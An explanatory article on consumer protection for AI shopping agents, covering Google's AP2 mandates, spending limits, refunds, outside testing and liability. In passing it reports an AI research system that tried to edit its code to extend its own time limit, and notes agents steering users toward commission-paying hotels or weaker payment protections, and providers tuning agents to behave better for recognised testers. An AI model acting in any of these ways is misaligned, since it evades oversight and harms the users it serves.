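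Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, warns that banks treat an agent's purchases as authorised even when it buys the wrong thing. The article's main source is the head of an identity-verification company, and courts may decide otherwise. Credit card rules also offer little help when an agent chooses badly. According to *Disputes Regulation Z*, a guide to these rules by the payment company Marqeta, a dispute about the quality of goods doesn't count as a billing error. If an agent orders water filters in the wrong size and the shop sends that size, the shop has done what it agreed to do, so the user depends on its returns policy.

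### What a signed record can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules that would let shops and banks see what a user had authorised. When the user is present for the purchase, it works like this:

1. The agent puts together a basket with the shop. The shop signs the basket, which commits it to supplying those goods.
2. The user's digital wallet provides a payment method.
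3. The user sees the final basket on a trusted screen and signs it, typically with a key stored on their phone or computer. This creates a "Cart Mandate", which records the exact products, price, destination and payment method, and the refund conditions if there are any.
4. The shop keeps the Cart Mandate. The card network and the bank can receive a separate "Payment Mandate", which shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.
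5. The bank approves the payment, sometimes after asking the user to confirm their identity.

Before an agent buys something in the user's absence, such as a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, the user signs an "Intent Mandate". It contains an expiry time and the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language. It can also specify the kind of product, the payment methods and whether the purchase must be refundable.

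If the user later disputes the payment, the shop can show the bank the signed mandate. Google Cloud gives the example of a user who wanted teal shoes but approved a basket with blue ones. The signature proves that the user approved the blue shoes, so the user is responsible. The record protects the shop, which is reasonable because the shop sent what the user signed for.

A record is less helpful when the agent has misunderstood the request. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an agent with a $400 limit that buys a $380 flight to Denver's main airport when the user meant a regional one. The purchase is within the limit, and the signature doesn't show which airport the user meant.

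The water-filter buyer might do better. If the delivery club was missing from the signed basket, the record would be good evidence that the buyer never agreed to it. But if the basket listed "delivery club, free trial" on its fourth line, the record would help the seller. In both cases, the record matters only once the buyer notices the $4 charge and disputes it.

AP2 also has a more basic limitation. In August 2026, Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, wrote that the protocol does not specify who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its evidence, in an article republished by Stuff as *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026). AP2 itself lists the user, the agent's developer, the shop and the payment network among those who might be accountable. It is meant to supply evidence that payment networks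 can use to set their own rules, so the networks, courts or lawmakers still have to decide who pays.

Luitel also suggests a use for these records that doesn't depend on the user. Suppose someone tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent tries to buy one anyway. Today, the shop would accept the order because the account has permission to pay and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. In Luitel's design, the agent carries a signed version of the instruction, which the shop checks before refusing the order. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do, but it would not expressly require records that link the companies involved.

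Banks are also asking for better records. On 22 September 2026, six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB) warned that agents were advancing faster than consumer protections. "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests," they wrote, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They want shops and banks to know when an agent is involved in a transaction, and agents' decisions to be more transparent. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) adds that the record should cover what the customer asked for, what authority they gave, and what happened before and after payment.

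One risk the banks described is that an agent might steer its user toward a payment method with weaker protections. The user would probably find out only when trying to get money back. The risk is real, though the banks have an interest in raising it because they lose business when customers pay in other ways.

### Limits that work while nobody is looking

Several other protections can prevent or reduce a loss without anyone reading a statement. Each works best against a particular kind of harm.

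| Protection | Harm it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Large losses, and long runs of purchases | Blocks some purchases the user wants |
| Fresh consent for every new recurring charge | Unwanted subscriptions | A few more prompts, and some wanted services don't start |
| Delayed or reversible actions | Wrong bookings, misdirected emails, deleted files | Waiting, missed offers, higher prices for refundable bookings |
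| Automated checks | Dangerous actions and breaches of the user's instructions | Computing costs and false alarms |
| Refunds by default | Financial losses from errors that somebody finds | Higher prices and some false claims |

A spending limit should apply to the total as well as to each purchase. An agent limited only to $50 per purchase could still spend $2,000 in 40 purchases. Even a low limit wouldn't stop a charge as small as the $4 delivery club.

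The agent must also be unable to change the limit. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of an AI system built to do scientific research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. The bank then enforces the limit, as long as the account can't be overdrawn.

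Sellers shouldn't know the user's spending limit either, since the German repair shops charged more when they knew the customer's limit. But the Agent Payments Protocol could reveal it. Shops need the Intent Mandate to fulfil an order the agent places while the user is away, and the mandate includes the agent's restatement of the user's request. If that restatement includes "don't spend more than $1,000", the seller may learn the most it can charge.

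A rule against new recurring charges without fresh consent would suit the delivery club better. The bank or card company would refuse the first payment unless the user had confirmed the subscription, so a user who ignored the message would pay nothing. Phone companies protected inattentive customers in a similar way when they stopped putting most other companies' charges on their bills. The drawback is that someone may also ignore a message about home insurance they need. Sellers might also try to disguise a subscription as a series of separate purchases, so the bank would have to check for repeated charges too. In September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework for agent purchases that requires the user's intent to be managed over time. The rule would fit naturally in that framework.

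Delays give people time to undo a mistake, but only if a person or an automated check finds it before the delay ends. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Providers can easily make some of these reversible, for example by holding each email for ten minutes or keeping deleted files for 30 days.

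Travel is more expensive to reverse. Suppose a refundable version of the $190 hotel room costs $15 more, the agent gets 1% of bookings wrong, and the user notices 60% of the wrong ones in time to cancel. The right to cancel is then worth

0.01 × 0.6 × $190 = $1.14

so the user would do better to take the cheaper room. The refundable one would make sense only if the agent got more than about 13% of bookings wrong, or if the user might want to cancel for other reasons.

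Automated checks can stop a harmful action before it happens, and in Anthropic's experiment they caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. If so, monitoring everything could nearly double the cost of an agent that costs $20 a month to run. A provider could save money by checking only before payments, messages and deletions. A useful check would compare the basket with the user's request and remove anything the user hadn't asked for. This could catch the delivery club, but a second AI model looking at the same checkout page might misread the ticked box as the first did.

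With refunds by default, a provider that discovers an error would repay everyone affected without waiting for them to ask. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect AI purchases, and if customers have to make a claim, they must first notice the mistake. If 1% of $30 purchases are wrong and users catch 40% of the errors, refunds on request cost an average of at most 12 cents per purchase, while refunding every error would cost 30 cents. Without default refunds, users lose the other 18 cents without knowing it. To refund errors that users miss, providers would have to look for them themselves.

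### Testing agents from outside

None of this would protect the guest whose agent chose a $190 hotel because the hotel paid a commission. The price is within the limit, the guest signed for it, and the provider's automated check may not be told to look for commissions. Someone else has to find out what a better agent would have booked.

An outside tester could check whether agents harm users by giving many agents the same task at the same moment, such as booking a room in Chicago for two nights under $200. The tester would record each agent's choice, the full price including fees, and the other rooms available at the time. Judges could rate the quality of each choice without knowing which agent had made it. Repeating the task would show whether an odd choice was a pattern or an accident. Changing one detail, such as the user's stated income, would show whether the agent treats some people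 worse.

Besides comparing agents with each other, the tester needs the list of available rooms, because the agents might all favour the same hotels.

Such tests need little data. Suppose the difference between two agents' prices for the same request at the same moment has a standard deviation of $15. About 30 pairs of bookings would then be enough to detect an $8 overcharge, whereas a traveller would need 390 trips booked each way.

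Researchers have already used these methods to study repair shops, financial advisers and AI shopping assistants. Testing commercial agents regularly and publishing the results by name would be harder. Consumer Reports is an obvious candidate for this work because it has tested products for American households for decades. It has already brought together companies including Visa and Stripe to discuss how agents should handle consent and loyalty (*Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*).

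A provider that recognised testers' accounts could make its agent behave better on them, so the accounts would need to look like ordinary users' accounts. Shops might also block the testers' agents. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that in March a federal court temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts, even though the users had given permission. An appeal was under way in June. If the ruling stands, independent testers may need a shop's consent to send agents into accounts on its site.

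Regulators could require access for testers, but the rules for agents are still developing. In Britain, the FCA published its Mills Review, a long-term study of AI in retail financial services, in July 2026, according to KPMG's *Bringing customers with you*. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers (Freshfields, 2026). This helps inattentive users because a firm can breach the duty even if nobody complains. But the duty applies to financial firms, and the company behind a shopping agent may not be one. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior managers at British online retailers and found that most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

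### Who should bear the losses

Some argue that companies should be responsible for harms they are better placed to prevent. Passi and Singh studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, where even specialists struggled to supervise them. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Otherwise, users become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share the work of oversight, and they ask deployers to give users time, training and authority. A person using an agent at home has no organisation to provide these, which strengthens the case for relying on the builder.

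There is also an economic argument for this view. Suppose an agent makes a million purchases a month, and 1% of them go wrong at a cost of $30 each, so users lose $300,000. The provider could halve the errors by spending $50,000 a month, which would save users $150,000. Individual users can't make this improvement themselves. If the provider refunds only the 10% of errors that users notice, the improvement saves it $15,000, so it has little financial reason to spend the $50,000. If it had to refund every error, it would save $150,000 and would make the improvement.

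The other side worries about abuse. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, warns that agents could help dishonest customers repeatedly buy, complain and collect refunds. Banks could then blacklist honest shops that have many disputed payments. Customers might also give careless instructions if someone else paid for the consequences.

Refunds would also raise prices. If they averaged 30 cents a purchase, the provider of an agent that makes 40 purchases a month would need to raise a $20 monthly subscription to about $32. The average user already loses that $12 through errors, so the higher price would mostly make an existing cost visible. But a careful user who catches most errors would pay more than before and partly subsidise everyone else.

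Some people may want an agent that does more. A provider that had to pay for every mistake might refuse to make expensive purchases or ask the user to approve each one, which would bring back approval fatigue.

Current law leaves most of this open. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to ask whether the company or person who deployed an agent had authorised what it did. Users could also argue that the agent's design was defective. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the AI. But the law applies to users too, so it doesn't establish that the developer should pay instead of them.

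The rules for British bank transfers are one model for sharing losses. When someone is tricked into sending money to a fraudster, the sending and receiving banks generally split the cost of reimbursement equally, up to £85,000. Freshfields warns that a similar rule for agents could expose payment firms to large losses, and suggests that these firms share the risk with agent developers by contract. A rule for agents should probably make the developer directly responsible for part of the loss, because a bank can't fix a model that misreads ticked boxes.

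A reasonable division of the losses would depend on what went wrong. The user would pay for the blue shoes they had seen and approved. The provider would pay if its agent ignored an instruction or joined a club the user hadn't asked to join, and could recover the money from a seller that had hidden the charge. People who wanted a less restricted agent could raise its limits and accept more of the risk. They should have to make that choice separately from the licence agreement, where hardly anyone would notice it.

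Even this division wouldn't deter harms that users can't see if only those who complain get refunds. Suppose a provider earns $10 each time it steers a guest to a hotel that costs $30 more. Steering 1,000 guests earns it $10,000. If 5% of them find out and get their $30 back, the provider pays $1,500 and keeps $8,500. If it has to repay all 1,000, it pays $30,000. Steering would then lose money on average if testers or regulators uncovered it more than a third of the time.
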